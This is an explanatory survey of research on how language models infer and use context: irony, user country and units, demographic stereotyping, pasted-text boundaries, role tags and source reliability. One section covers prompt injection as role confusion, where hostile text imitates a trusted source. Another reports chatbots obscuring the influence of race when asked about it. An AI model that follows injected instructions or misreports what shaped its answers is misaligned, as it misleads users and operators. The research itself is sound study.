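AI models also have difficulty interpreting online comments. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 4,735 questions from real Chinese comments and the posts before them. Eight models averaged 68.7%, compared with 90.8% for people, though the average gives little indication of how well the best models did. The models often recognised that a comment was ironic or playful but misunderstood how the joke worked or what the writer was doing with it.

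In other languages, a model may lack the local conventions, which are part of the context just as local units of measurement are. In an example from *VakyArth* (2026), a test in four Indian languages, someone arrives late and their aunt says in Punjabi that the VIP has come and the programme can begin. The remark is sarcastic, but all five models interpreted it as a warm welcome.

People sometimes disagree on what a speaker meant. In *CEI* (2026), the best of seven models scored 25%, where guessing would score 12.5% and majority agreement among people was 54%. People agreed most on sarcasm, the models' worst category, but even there their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A low score on items that people disagree on is weak evidence of misunderstanding, because the context provided may not determine what the speaker meant.

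### Acting on an implied meaning

In all of these tests, a model has to say what an utterance means. An assistant also has to act on its interpretation, and sometimes decide whether to ask first. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which a model places coloured blocks on a grid. An instruction might be to stack three green blocks and then build a yellow stack beside them. The instruction doesn't give the height of the yellow stack, but the natural inference is three blocks.

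Two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa, each gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. The natural inference about the missing detail was always right for Pia but right for only four of the 12 for Lisa. After every turn, the model saw the structure the speaker had intended, so it could learn the relevant context, which was how reliable each speaker's omissions were.

In the first experiment, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. All three made the natural inference with Pia at least 88% of the time, without being told to. When instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's was 0.3 points lower and Claude's only 0.1. People showed a larger difference than any of the models. When instructions were complete, the models' confidence stayed high with both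 speakers, so they were not simply less confident in everything Lisa said.

The second experiment replaced the ratings with points. The model gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could ask one question per turn for a 5-point deduction. Asking and then building correctly earns a net 5 points, so the model should ask whenever its inference has less than a 75% chance of being right. That chance is 100% with Pia and 33% with Lisa. Once a model has learned this, it should ask Pia nothing and ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions.

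| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this strategy. GPT-5.1 had adjusted its confidence the most in the first experiment, yet it asked almost no questions. Gemini asked about nearly every omission, whoever was speaking. It was much more accurate than GPT-5.1, but its questions lost it many points. These figures imply roughly 184 points per game for GPT-5.1, 166 for Gemini and 225 for Claude. A builder that made no mistakes and knew both speakers from the start would earn 340.

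Bila and colleagues compare this with people who had played the confidence version and could type questions, although nobody answered them. The 40 people who asked at least one question asked questions on 37% of Lisa's turns and 28% of Pia's. They therefore distinguished between the speakers, but they also asked Pia far more than they needed to. Asking lost them no points and brought no information, so the comparison shows that people were sensitive to the speaker, but not that they would have played the scored game better.

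The two speakers, Pia and Lisa, left out the same amount of information, but they differed in whether the listener could safely fill it in. When the models compared them after the confidence experiment, all three described Pia as easier to follow but wrongly described Lisa as leaving out more.

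## Facts about the user that are inferred but not used

A model can infer something about a speaker without acting on it, as GPT-5.1 did in the block-building game. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) measures inference and use separately and on a much larger scale, using the speaker's home country, which people often give away in conversation.

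### Naming the country and choosing the unit

The CAPRI dataset has 4,992 conversations in which a user talks to a chatbot about a picture. In one of them, a customer wants help with a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The chatbot asks for a name and phone number, and the customer gives "Antoine" and 06 12 34 56 78. Later he asks what the temperature is. If the thermometer reads 40 °C, the useful answer for Antoine is 40 °C, whereas an American customer called James needs 104 °F.

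The conversations cover ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. Other cues include postcodes and shops, such as Fnac in France or Flipkart in India. In 3,672 conversations, the user asks for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, so the country determines the right unit. In the rest, the user asks for a vaguer word, such as "evening" or "few".

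Each conversation comes in several versions: the bare question, versions with one or two cues, and one in which the user states "I am from France". For each version, Miao and colleagues asked the model where the user was from and, separately, had it answer the user's question. They scored only the unit in the answer, not whether the model read the thermometer correctly. The prompt told the model to suit its answer to the user's cultural background, so discretion alone doesn't explain answers that ignored it.

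Asking the model for the user's country tests whether it gives each possible country the right weight in the weighted average from the date example. We can then ask the user's question to see whether those weights affect the answer, much as a speaker in the Rational Speech Act model chooses words to suit the listener.

Without cues, the models almost never named the right country. After one cue they named it about 80% of the time, and after two almost always. They chose the right unit 30–60% of the time without cues, but this accuracy rose much more slowly and was still well below their accuracy on the country after both cues. When the user stated the country, the gap narrowed for every model family except Llama, so Llama's errors came at least partly from failing to connect a known country with its units.

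The cues were clear enough that annotators who had lived in the relevant country chose the expected unit 91% of the time. But Miao and colleagues had removed annotators who mostly answered wrongly, so this score can't be fairly compared with the models' scores. The researchers also ran a small test on prices, using conversations translated into French, Korean and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL-32B could infer where the user was from by the language alone, but without other cues it still answered in dollars 29% of the time.

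Given only the bare question, the models mostly declined to name a country, and those that did name one favoured the US. They preferred metric units, which Americans rarely use, but gave prices in dollars. These preferences could all come from one consistent set of priors. If a model gives the US a 30% probability and spreads the other 70% thinly over countries that use the metric system, its best guess at the country is the US, its best temperature unit is Celsius, and its best currency is the dollar, because no other currency is as likely. The models' starting scores are harder to explain. A program that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in about 74% of these conversations, well above where the models began.

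### Working out the country first

Letting the models reason in writing improved their choice of unit, and telling them to infer the user's background before answering improved it much more. With that instruction, the best models chose the right unit at least as often as they had named the user's country correctly. They can do better on units than on countries because a model that mistakes a French user for a Brazilian one still answers in Celsius.

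The instruction helped larger models most. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had almost no gap left after a single cue, while the small Qwen and Gemma models kept a sizeable one. Miao and colleagues also searched the written reasoning for explicit links between background and unit, such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". The search relied on connecting words like "so" and missed links that a model left implicit, but the share of cases with a link rose steeply with model size, from 3% for the smallest Gemma model to 37% for the next size up and 93% for the version with 31 billion parameters.

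All of the models were small or inexpensive. Flash-Lite is a low-cost model built for quick replies, and the others had at most 32 billion parameters. The strongest assistants of late 2026 are far larger and usually reason before answering, so they probably get units wrong less often. CAPRI is therefore better evidence that a model can infer context without using it than of how often the best systems do this.

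Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) had already found a related gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Models usually scored over 10 percentage points higher on cultural questions when asked in English and told where the user lived than when asked in the local language without being told. Some of this difference may come from weaker skills in the local language. The comparison also doesn't show whether a model failed to infer the country or inferred it but failed to use it, a distinction that CAPRI adds. Researchers have found the same gap between inferring and using context with news sources.

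### When the question already gives the unit

A model can fail to adapt even when it doesn't have to infer anything. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models for national income per person, food prices and distances between cities in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, and told them which unit to use. When the prompt didn't specify a unit, the models mostly used the conventional one for the data: dollars for national income, kilograms or pounds for food depending on the country, and kilometres for distances in Germany.

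Accuracy fell when the question used a different unit from the one used in the country. Bui and colleagues capped each answer's percentage error at 100% and subtracted the average error from 100 to get a score. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 when asked for the price per kilogram and 29 when asked for the price per pound. The conversion takes a single division, but a model that answers immediately has to recall the price and the conversion factor and do the arithmetic without writing anything down.

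The table shows how much scores in unfamiliar units differed from the same models' direct-answer scores in the usual unit. "Large" models have at least 70 billion parameters.

| Data and usual unit | Small, direct answer | Small, with reasoning | Large, direct answer | Large, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National income, dollars | −77% | −44% | −72% | +1% |
| Food prices, kilograms | −33% | −14% | −59% | −8% |
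| Food prices, pounds | −34% | −33% | −29% | −9% |
| Distances, kilometres | −64% | −42% | −58% | −4% |
| Distances, miles | −74% | −50% | −73% | −8% |

The averages include rare units such as the Thai wa, which make the problem look worse than most users would find it. For example, Llama 3.3 scored only four points lower in miles than in kilometres. Currencies are a more serious problem, because people everywhere need their own. The large models did worst with the currencies of low-income countries. Asking in Korean for amounts in won didn't help, and Llama 3.3 still scored 38 points lower than it did in dollars.

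Written reasoning nearly removed the loss in accuracy in large models, as it did in CAPRI, but Bui and colleagues estimate that it added roughly 180–300% to the cost of an answer, since the models usually began from the familiar unit and converted. A user in Eritrea therefore pays more than an American for the same fact or gets a less accurate answer. Giving the assistant a currency converter would be cheaper.

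### Answers that change for the wrong reason

Besides keeping an answer the same when the context should change it, a model can change an answer when it shouldn't. CAPRI's vaguer questions contain a mild example. When Miao and colleagues showed Gemini pictures of clocks and asked for the time of day, a single country cue changed one of its answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so Gemini was reacting to the presence of a cue but hardly to which country it indicated.

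In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2, asking for medical, salary and legal advice that should not depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled identity through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and recorded how each signal changed the answers. The changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users signalled in the same way, but only 0.66 between users of the same race signalled in different ways. The kind of signal therefore mattered more than the group it indicated, so a changed answer alone does not show that a model used an inferred identity.

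A pronoun that refers to one person can change which pronoun a model chooses for another. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) gave five open models sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash" and made them choose between "he" and "she". The blank refers to the customer, whose gender is unknown. In some trials, the researchers first added "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair". Here "she" is the technician, so the sentence doesn't indicate the customer's gender.

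The researchers used 360 sentences in 180 pairs, each in five settings: alone, after a sentence with "she", after one with "he", and after each of two irrelevant statements, such as "The sky is blue". The five models, which had 7.6 to 22 billion parameters, gave at least 200 valid answers per sentence in each setting. All five tended to repeat the gender of the irrelevant pronoun, especially when it was feminine. In most of them, that pronoun predicted the answer better than anything else the researchers measured, including stereotypes about the role. Four of the five models chose pronouns partly in line with such stereotypes when the sentence stood alone, but this pattern mostly disappeared when another sentence came before it.

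Simple repetition does not fully explain the results. Kumar and colleagues compared each pair of sentences in both orders and checked whether the relationship between the two pronouns changed by more than shifts in each pronoun's average could explain. It did for 19% of pairs in Qwen 2.5 and 52% in Phi-4, with the other models in between. A fixed bias combined with a habit of copying could not produce the answers for those pairs.

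The models may also have misread the sentences. In a separate check, they correctly identified who the blank referred to only 45–74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If a model took the blank to mean the technician, it would be reasonable to write "she" again. The error would then be one of grammar, not a sign that a stranger's gender had influenced the guess about the customer. Kumar and colleagues tested no people and did not let the models reason before answering, so the result may not hold for larger models that do.

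### When adapting becomes stereotyping

Miao and colleagues chose units because they are relatively safe to adapt. A country standardises its units, but its people differ in their values and tastes, and some belong to two cultures. Adapting answers about values or tastes to an inferred background can mean treating a person as a typical member of a group.

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the way a user reveals an identity shows whether they want it taken into account. A student who asks for university suggestions and adds "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want to hear about historically Black colleges. A student who mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities has not asked for that, and may not be Black. In about 120,000 requests for universities or neighbourhoods, chatbots shifted their suggestions towards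 the user's apparent race in both situations, though less when the user only implied it. When asked afterwards whether race had played a part, the chatbots obscured its influence.

Ignoring identity altogether also has a drawback. Kantharuban and colleagues found that when requests contained no sign of race, the suggestions resembled those given to White users. Users of other races had to reveal more about themselves to get suggestions that suited them equally well.

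In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) propose that a model should remember the identity a user states and otherwise stay neutral. The three small models they tested did neither reliably. Using probes, they found that mentions of stereotyped hobbies and foods changed what the models' activations encoded about the user. In one conversation, the model took a user for a woman after he asked about clothing design, even though he had introduced himself as a man.

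In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view, that models should adapt to a user's age or gender only when the user explicitly asks. They tested eight models that take speech as input. Most could often recognise a speaker's age or gender from the voice but failed to adapt when asked to, the same gap as in CAPRI. Stating the age or gender in text improved adaptation but also increased stereotyping in answers where neither should have mattered. Similarly, Veselovsky and colleagues found that stating the user's country made models' stories more alike and more stereotyped. Getting models to use more of what they infer, as CAPRI recommends, could therefore make their answers worse unless the models also learn when those inferences are relevant.

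Waiting for users to ask is sensible for universities but too strict for units, since few people think to ask for Celsius. It seems to matter that a user's country almost always determines the unit they want, while race has very little bearing on where someone should study. Mistakes with units also seem easier to spot, because an American who gets a temperature in Celsius notices at once, but a student cannot see which universities the chatbot would have suggested to somebody else. A chatbot can avoid guessing by giving temperatures in both units, though CAPRI's answer format did not allow this.

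Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, also object that users cannot see, contest or opt out of silent adaptation. They compared film recommendations from five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, after conversations with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age. Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations in all five models, while hints that the user was White shifted them in none. Removing the matching pattern from the activations often suppressed a shift in the three smaller models. Telling a model to ignore demographics often worked less well and occasionally made the recommendations more stereotyped.

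## Who wrote which part of the input

Users often paste other people's emails, reports and code into a message and type their own requests above or below them. An assistant that searches the web or runs programs also receives text from those sources. All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model has to work out who wrote each part. For example, "Please send me the figures by Friday" is a request to the assistant if the user typed it, but somebody else's request to the user if it comes from a pasted email.

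### A remark typed below a pasted text

Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, studied a harmless case in which a user asks a model to edit a text, pastes the text, and then types a remark on the next line, such as "I barely slept last night." The remark requests nothing and isn't part of the text, but nothing in the message marks where the pasted text ends. The model may edit the remark too and return it as part of the finished text, which Panthi and colleagues call absorption. The result reads fluently, so a user in a hurry may send it without noticing.

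Their benchmark, SEAM, has 300 texts, 50 from each of six public collections. Two collections contain code, and the others contain short prose, long prose, scientific passages and technical posts. For each text, Panthi and colleagues wrote six versions of the message, all with the same request. One version is a control with no remark. In three others, a casual remark follows the text on the next line, after a blank line, or outside a pair of markers that show where the text begins and ends. Another version has the markers and an instruction to leave out anything outside them. The last has no markers, but its remark suits the kind of text above it, such as a code comment below code. The casual remarks come from a list of 24, on subjects such as delayed trains, the dentist and oat milk.

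To score a reply, a program first separates the edited text from the rest of the reply. It then searches the edited text for a distinctive phrase from the remark, the phrase's main words in any order, or, in prose, a sentence that implies the same thing. It ignores anything that also appears in the model's edit of the control version. A model that mentions the remark only outside the edited text, for example to say it left the remark out, does not count as having absorbed it.

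The check for meaning catches remarks that a model has rewritten. In one technical post, DeepSeek V4 Pro worked the user's remark about barely sleeping into the programming question, so that the post's author was now unable, "after a sleepless night", to judge whether the approach was justified. Claude Opus 4.8 ended a scientific passage with a remark about the office chairs upstairs. Instead of leaving the remark out, it adapted it to the style of the passage, changing "way more comfortable" to "considerably more comfortable".

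The table gives the share of texts in which the remark was absorbed, for three leading models released between February and July 2026 and for all 20 models.

| Version of the message | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Range, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual remark on the next line | 19% | 32% | 29% | 8–67% |
| Casual remark after a blank line | 21% | 37% | 32% | 12–72% |
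| Casual remark outside markers | 2% | 12% | 3% | 1–35% |
| Markers and an instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–12% |
| Matching remark on the next line | 56% | 65% | 64% | 25–65% |

Every model absorbed some of the casual remarks on the next line, with rates from 7.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 66.7% for OLMo 2 32B. More capable models did not do consistently better. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested, absorbed fewer of these remarks than any of the three leading models. The program may have missed some loose paraphrases, so the true rates could be higher.

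Panthi and colleagues did not test people, but a careful reader could surely find the boundary in many of these messages. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash added "Oat milk lattes are overrated, honestly" to a sentence about vaccines. Other cases are less clear. For prose, the request was to improve "the following passage", which could mean everything below the request. The model was told to return only the revised passage, so it had no room to ask a question, and deleting a sentence that the user wanted to keep would also be a mistake. The model may therefore have absorbed some remarks out of caution, even though it had detected that they might be out of place.

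It is also unclear how often users write such messages. In two collections of real conversations, Panthi and colleagues found about 20,000 messages that seemed to combine a pasted text with the user's own request. Two annotators checked a random sample of 100, and one accepted 94 and the other 93. However, a request is presumably easier to recognise as the user's own words than an idle remark is.

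The models did much better with some kinds of text than with others. Opus, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two DeepSeek models treated 0–2% of casual remarks below code as part of the text, but 86–98% of those below short prose. We would expect this from a system that weighs contexts by how well they explain the input, as in the example of the dates. A sentence about coffee is very unlikely to be part of a program, so it almost certainly comes from the user, but below a single sentence of ordinary prose it could conceivably be the next sentence.

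The same reasoning may explain why a blank line didn't help. No model absorbed significantly fewer remarks with it, and three absorbed significantly more. Writers put blank lines between the paragraphs of one text as well as between a text and a comment on it, so a blank line is weak evidence of who wrote what follows.

### Markers, instructions and matching remarks

Markers are much better evidence than a blank line, because they show where the text ends. They significantly reduced absorption in 19 of the 20 models, and at least halved it in 15. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where absorption fell only from 7.7% to 7.3%. With markers, Opus often mentioned the remark separately from the edited text, so it had distinguished the two. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's edits still contained a paraphrase of the remark.

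Adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers brought the absorption rate to zero for all three leading models. But Panthi and colleagues found that 16 of the 50 Python programs Opus returned with this instruction were no longer valid, while all 50 were valid when the message had markers without the instruction. Half of the 16 were invalid because Opus had copied the marker lines into the program. A low absorption rate therefore doesn't guarantee a good edit, and the researchers did not measure the quality of the edits more broadly.

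Users are unlikely to type markers themselves, but the software they paste text into can add them. Panthi and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, began marking pasted text in its VS Code chat box in September 2026. It marks any paste with more than 800 characters or more than two line breaks. By their count, this rule would leave 100 of the 300 SEAM texts unmarked, including all 50 pieces of short prose, where the leading models made most of their errors. Paste marking also can't help when someone writes a text and a remark in another program and pastes both together, or dictates the whole message.

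Claude Code also marks text written by other models. It can hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate run of a model that reports back to the main one. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), since September these reports have arrived indented and under a header that names their source, so that the main model does not mistake them for its own instructions. Indenting every line may be an advantage, because Panthi and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which marking throughout a text worked better than markers at its start and end.

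Without markers, the models relied heavily on style to tell the remark from the text. When the remark matched the text's style, absorption rose in 19 of the 20 models, significantly in 17. The increase was largest for code, where Opus absorbed none of the casual remarks but 81% of those written as code comments, and Gemini's rate rose from 1% to 76%.

Not all of these are failures of inference, though. One comment is a note to benchmark "the serialization bottleneck in staging", which is the kind of note programmers leave in their files. One scientific remark is that recent work by Nakamura and colleagues suggests an alternative strategy. A person who saw only the message could not tell whether these lines belonged to the pasted text. Other remarks clearly don't belong to it, such as a complaint that the author's adviser found the section poorly supported. SEAM pools both kinds, so its highest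 rates combine remarks that a model should have recognised with remarks whose source is unclear from the message. Asking people where they think each pasted text ends could separate the two.

The pattern reversed in one case, where Opus absorbed 84% of the casual remarks below short prose but only 50% of the ones meant to match it. The matching remarks had no capital letters or full stops, which may have made them look more like chat messages.

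### Role tags, and what probes find inside the model

In SEAM, the boundary lies inside a single user message. Between messages, the software that runs a chat model does mark the boundary, with a role tag around each part of the input that shows whether the text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Many models have a separate tag for their own written reasoning. The tags consist of special tokens, which differ between model families.

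A role tag also indicates how the model should use the text. The model should treat the user's text as a request to answer and its own reasoning as work to build on. It may use information in a tool's output, such as a web page, but should not obey instructions there. If instructions conflict, the developer's take priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool's output. To follow these rules, the model must keep track of which text has which tag.

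Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used probes to test whether it does. Ordinary conversations are unsuitable for training such a probe because each tag nearly always appears with the same style of text. Text with the user's tag tends to sound like a question, and text with the reasoning tag tends to sound like someone working through a problem. A probe could therefore appear to detect the tag when it had only learned to recognise the style.

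Ye and colleagues avoided this by placing the same 250 passages of ordinary text, each 1,024 tokens long, inside the tags for the developer, the user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and a tool in turn. They trained a linear probe to identify the enclosing tag from the activations at each token. Because the text was identical under all five tags, the probe could not rely on wording. They also left out the activations at the tags themselves and added filler text to some versions, so that the probe could not rely on a token's position.

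Ye and colleagues first applied the probe to a conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, how to grow tomatoes. The model reasons and answers, and the user asks a follow-up question. They ran the same words through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with the entire conversation inside the user's tag. The table shows the average probability the probe assigned to each part's original role.

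| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All under the user's tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's answer | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probe still classified the reasoning as reasoning both without tags and with only the user's tag, and gave the user a probability of only 2%. If the activations had depended only on the tags, the probe would have had no information to use in the first version and would have assigned everything to the user in the second. Ye and colleagues conclude that style and tags affect the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect. Even a simple phrase like "The user wants", which is typical of this model's reasoning, may have as much effect as the real tag.

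They found a similar pattern in 200 real conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Placing each whole conversation inside a tool's tag shifted the probes' readings only slightly toward the tool. The probes still gave the users' messages a 76–88% probability of coming from the user, compared with 84–100% under the correct tag. The probability for the tool rose only to 9–20%. The models' own answers kept an 85–98% probability of coming from the model.

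Hostile text can exploit this weakness by imitating a source that the model trusts more, a problem that security researchers call prompt injection.

Each tag changes the activations in a consistent way when the text is neutral, which is how the probes could learn to tell the five tags apart. A tag and a style are both evidence about the source, but these models seem to give more weight to the style. A model that relies on style will seldom be wrong, because the two rarely disagree in ordinary conversations. Chat models also have a lot of practice at recognising styles, because they are trained on vast amounts of text without role tags before developers train them on conversations. In the invented grammars, by contrast, labels in training kept some models from learning to infer the source.

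Ye and colleagues go further and argue that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. Their probes can't establish that, because each probe detects the pattern that tags produce in neutral text, and a model might store the tag in another form when the style contradicts it. One could check by training a second probe on text whose style and tag often disagree and testing whether it can recover the tag.

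There is some evidence that models can keep track of who wrote which part of their input. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a search in 25 models for an internal mark that sets a model's own messages apart from text in other roles. Thirteen had one, and when the researchers added it to a user's message, the model claimed the message as its own. The ability to track authorship may therefore differ a good deal between models, and Ye and colleagues tested only four.

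### Why markers can help when tags barely register

Plain markers around a pasted text greatly reduce absorption, while official role tags hardly change what the probes detect. These results can be reconciled because Panthi and colleagues measured the models' output, and Ye and colleagues measured their internal representations. A model can leave out a remark by editing whatever lies between two markers, without representing the remark as the work of a different author.

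SEAM's markers are lines of ordinary characters inside the user's message, whereas role tags are special tokens around a whole message. SEAM's markers also agree with the style of the text, since the casual remark outside them usually sounds unlike the text inside, while Ye and colleagues deliberately made the tag and the style disagree. SEAM never tested its markers with a remark written in the same style as the text inside them, so nobody knows whether they would work as well without that contrast.

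Only gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b appear in both studies. Markers reduced their absorption from 35% to 16% and from 39% to 18%, respectively, so the difference in models doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Among the four models with probes, these two also showed the smallest rise in the probability of the tool when Ye and colleagues put users' messages under the tool's tag.

Other experiments show that labels can strongly affect output. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) added a wrong statement to a question and changed only the word in front of it. GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong statement 96% of the time after "Instruction:", 72% of the time with no label, and 11% of the time after "Example:". Three other models showed the same order. The effect almost disappeared when the model had to calculate the answer rather than repeat the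 statement. Like the markers in SEAM, these labels were ordinary words, but they described the text's purpose as well as marking its boundary.

Real role tags can change output too. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same faulty reasoning, such as "5 × 16 = 96", under different role tags and found that the tag affected how often models pointed out the error.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the effect of a tag from the effects of wording and position. They gave 14 open models pairs of harmless, conflicting instructions, such as two ways of capitalising the names in a file, and recorded which one each model followed. One instruction came from the operator, the company or person who sets up the assistant. The researchers sent it either under its real tag or inside a user's message with a line describing it as the operator's policy.

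The two gpt-oss models were also among those tested here. When the operator's instruction came last, they followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it had its real tag, but in only 54–63% if it appeared as labelled text, excluding replies that followed neither instruction. The tag therefore affects what these models do, even though the probes found that style usually outweighs it. The tag probably mattered here because the instructions were short commands that anyone could have written, so they had little style to outweigh it.

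The real tag was sometimes a disadvantage. When the task was to call a tool or write a file and the operator's instruction came first, every model followed that instruction over the competing one less often when it was under the real tag than when it was labelled text. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. This may be due less to the tag than to the text around it, because these models' formats also put the descriptions of the available tools under the operator's tag.

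Laddha and colleagues also found that dividing a text into separate messages can greatly change how a model uses it, even when the words and role tags stay the same. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the earlier one 72–95% of the time. When each had its own message, that fell to 23–63%. Warnings about the conflict were also rare. A search for typical phrases found a warning or a hedge in at most 3% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions.

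An experiment could settle the matter by measuring output and internal representations in the same models, on the same messages. Researchers could use the SEAM texts, with both casual and matching remarks, and an open model such as gpt-oss-20b. They would send each pasted text and remark in four ways: together without markers, together with plain markers, as two user messages, and as two messages with the pasted text under a tool's tag. Comparing the last two would show what the tag adds beyond the message boundary. For every reply, they would record whether the model absorbed the remark and what a probe detected while the model processed the remark. They would train that probe on neutral text to distinguish pasted from typed words, since the existing probes distinguish only roles.

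If markers reduced absorption but left the probe's readings unchanged, the model would be using the boundary without representing a change of author, at least in a form that the probe can detect. If the readings changed too, plain markers would be changing how the model represents the author, which role tags often fail to do. The researchers could then shift the activations directly towards "typed by the user" and check whether the model left out more remarks. Remarks that match the surrounding text in style would be the most informative, because the model could find the boundary only from the marker or the tag.

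## News sites and fiction as sources

An assistant that searches the web usually receives the address of each page along with its text, so it doesn't have to infer who published it. It still has to judge how far to trust the publisher and what kind of text the page contains. A figure from a careful news agency deserves more weight than the same figure from a site that often publishes falsehoods. A report of a human head crawling across the seabed should be read as fiction in a collection of horror stories, but as a claim about real events in a coroner's file.

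### How much a site's reliability matters

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give more weight to reliable news sites than to unreliable ones. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, has 4,248 questions with numerical answers. A model answers a question, reads that a named news site gives some figure, and answers again. Some questions come from trivia collections and real web searches. Others come from opinion surveys and World Bank statistics that models are unlikely to have memorised, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984.

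The researchers chose 132 sites, with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable ones at each of three levels of popularity. Each site's reliability score combines several existing sets of ratings. To create a claim, they multiplied the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, and attributed the result to a site regardless of its reliability. Reliable sites were therefore wrong as often as unreliable ones, but a model shown one claim at a time could not detect this.

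Suppose a model is asked what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973, and it answers 50% (the numbers in this example are invented). It then reads that a site with a reliability of 0.9 "said the answer is 20" and changes its answer to 35%, a shift of 15 points. If the model moved only 5 points, to 45%, when the same claim came from a site with a reliability of 0.3, it would be giving the more reliable site more weight, as it should.

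Ashkinaze and colleagues measure this tendency, which they call source discernment, with a rank correlation:

source discernment = ρ(|second answer − first answer|, reliability of the site)

To calculate it, they rank all the trials by the size of the shift and again by the reliability of the site, then correlate the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A second measure, truth discernment, replaces the site's reliability with how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer. In the example, the first answer was wrong by 10 points and the claim by 20, so the value is 10 − 20 = −10, and a discerning model would hardly change its answer.

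Source discernment was close to zero for all 13 models, at 0.02 to 0.06, across about 670,000 trials. The table shows the share of correct first answers that each of five models kept after reading a false claim.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
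| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

Even a model that judged sites perfectly could not score 1, because the shifts are measured in each question's units. A question whose answer is in the millions produces larger shifts than one about percentages, whichever site makes the claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same true or false figure. Counting each tie as half a success, the shift was larger for the more reliable site in 51–52% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Ties must be common, since the models kept their first answer in 48% of all trials. But even if half of the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the more reliable site produced the larger shift in only 54% of the rest.

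The site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. Both effects are tiny, and for the most part the site's name made no difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's negative truth discernment means that its answers shifted more in response to claims that led it away from the truth. We would expect this from a model that accepts most claims indiscriminately, because when its first answer is right, the worst claims cause the largest shifts. Newer and larger models were generally better at judging claims and keeping correct answers, but no better at judging sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that reasoning ability helps a model judge a claim, whereas judging a site requires specific knowledge of that site. Models that already know the answer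 also may not need to use the site's reliability. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, so a site's reliability could make much difference only on the questions it had initially got wrong.

The models also used outside information best on the kinds of questions they could already answer. This is a problem for web search, which is mainly meant to supply what a model doesn't know. The models' first answers were 93% more accurate for countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for others.

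### Misjudging a site and ignoring one's own judgment

A model can show low source discernment because it fails to infer context, misjudging which sites are reliable, or because it fails to use context, judging reliability well but shifting its answer by the same amount regardless of the source. CAPRI made the same distinction for users' home countries.

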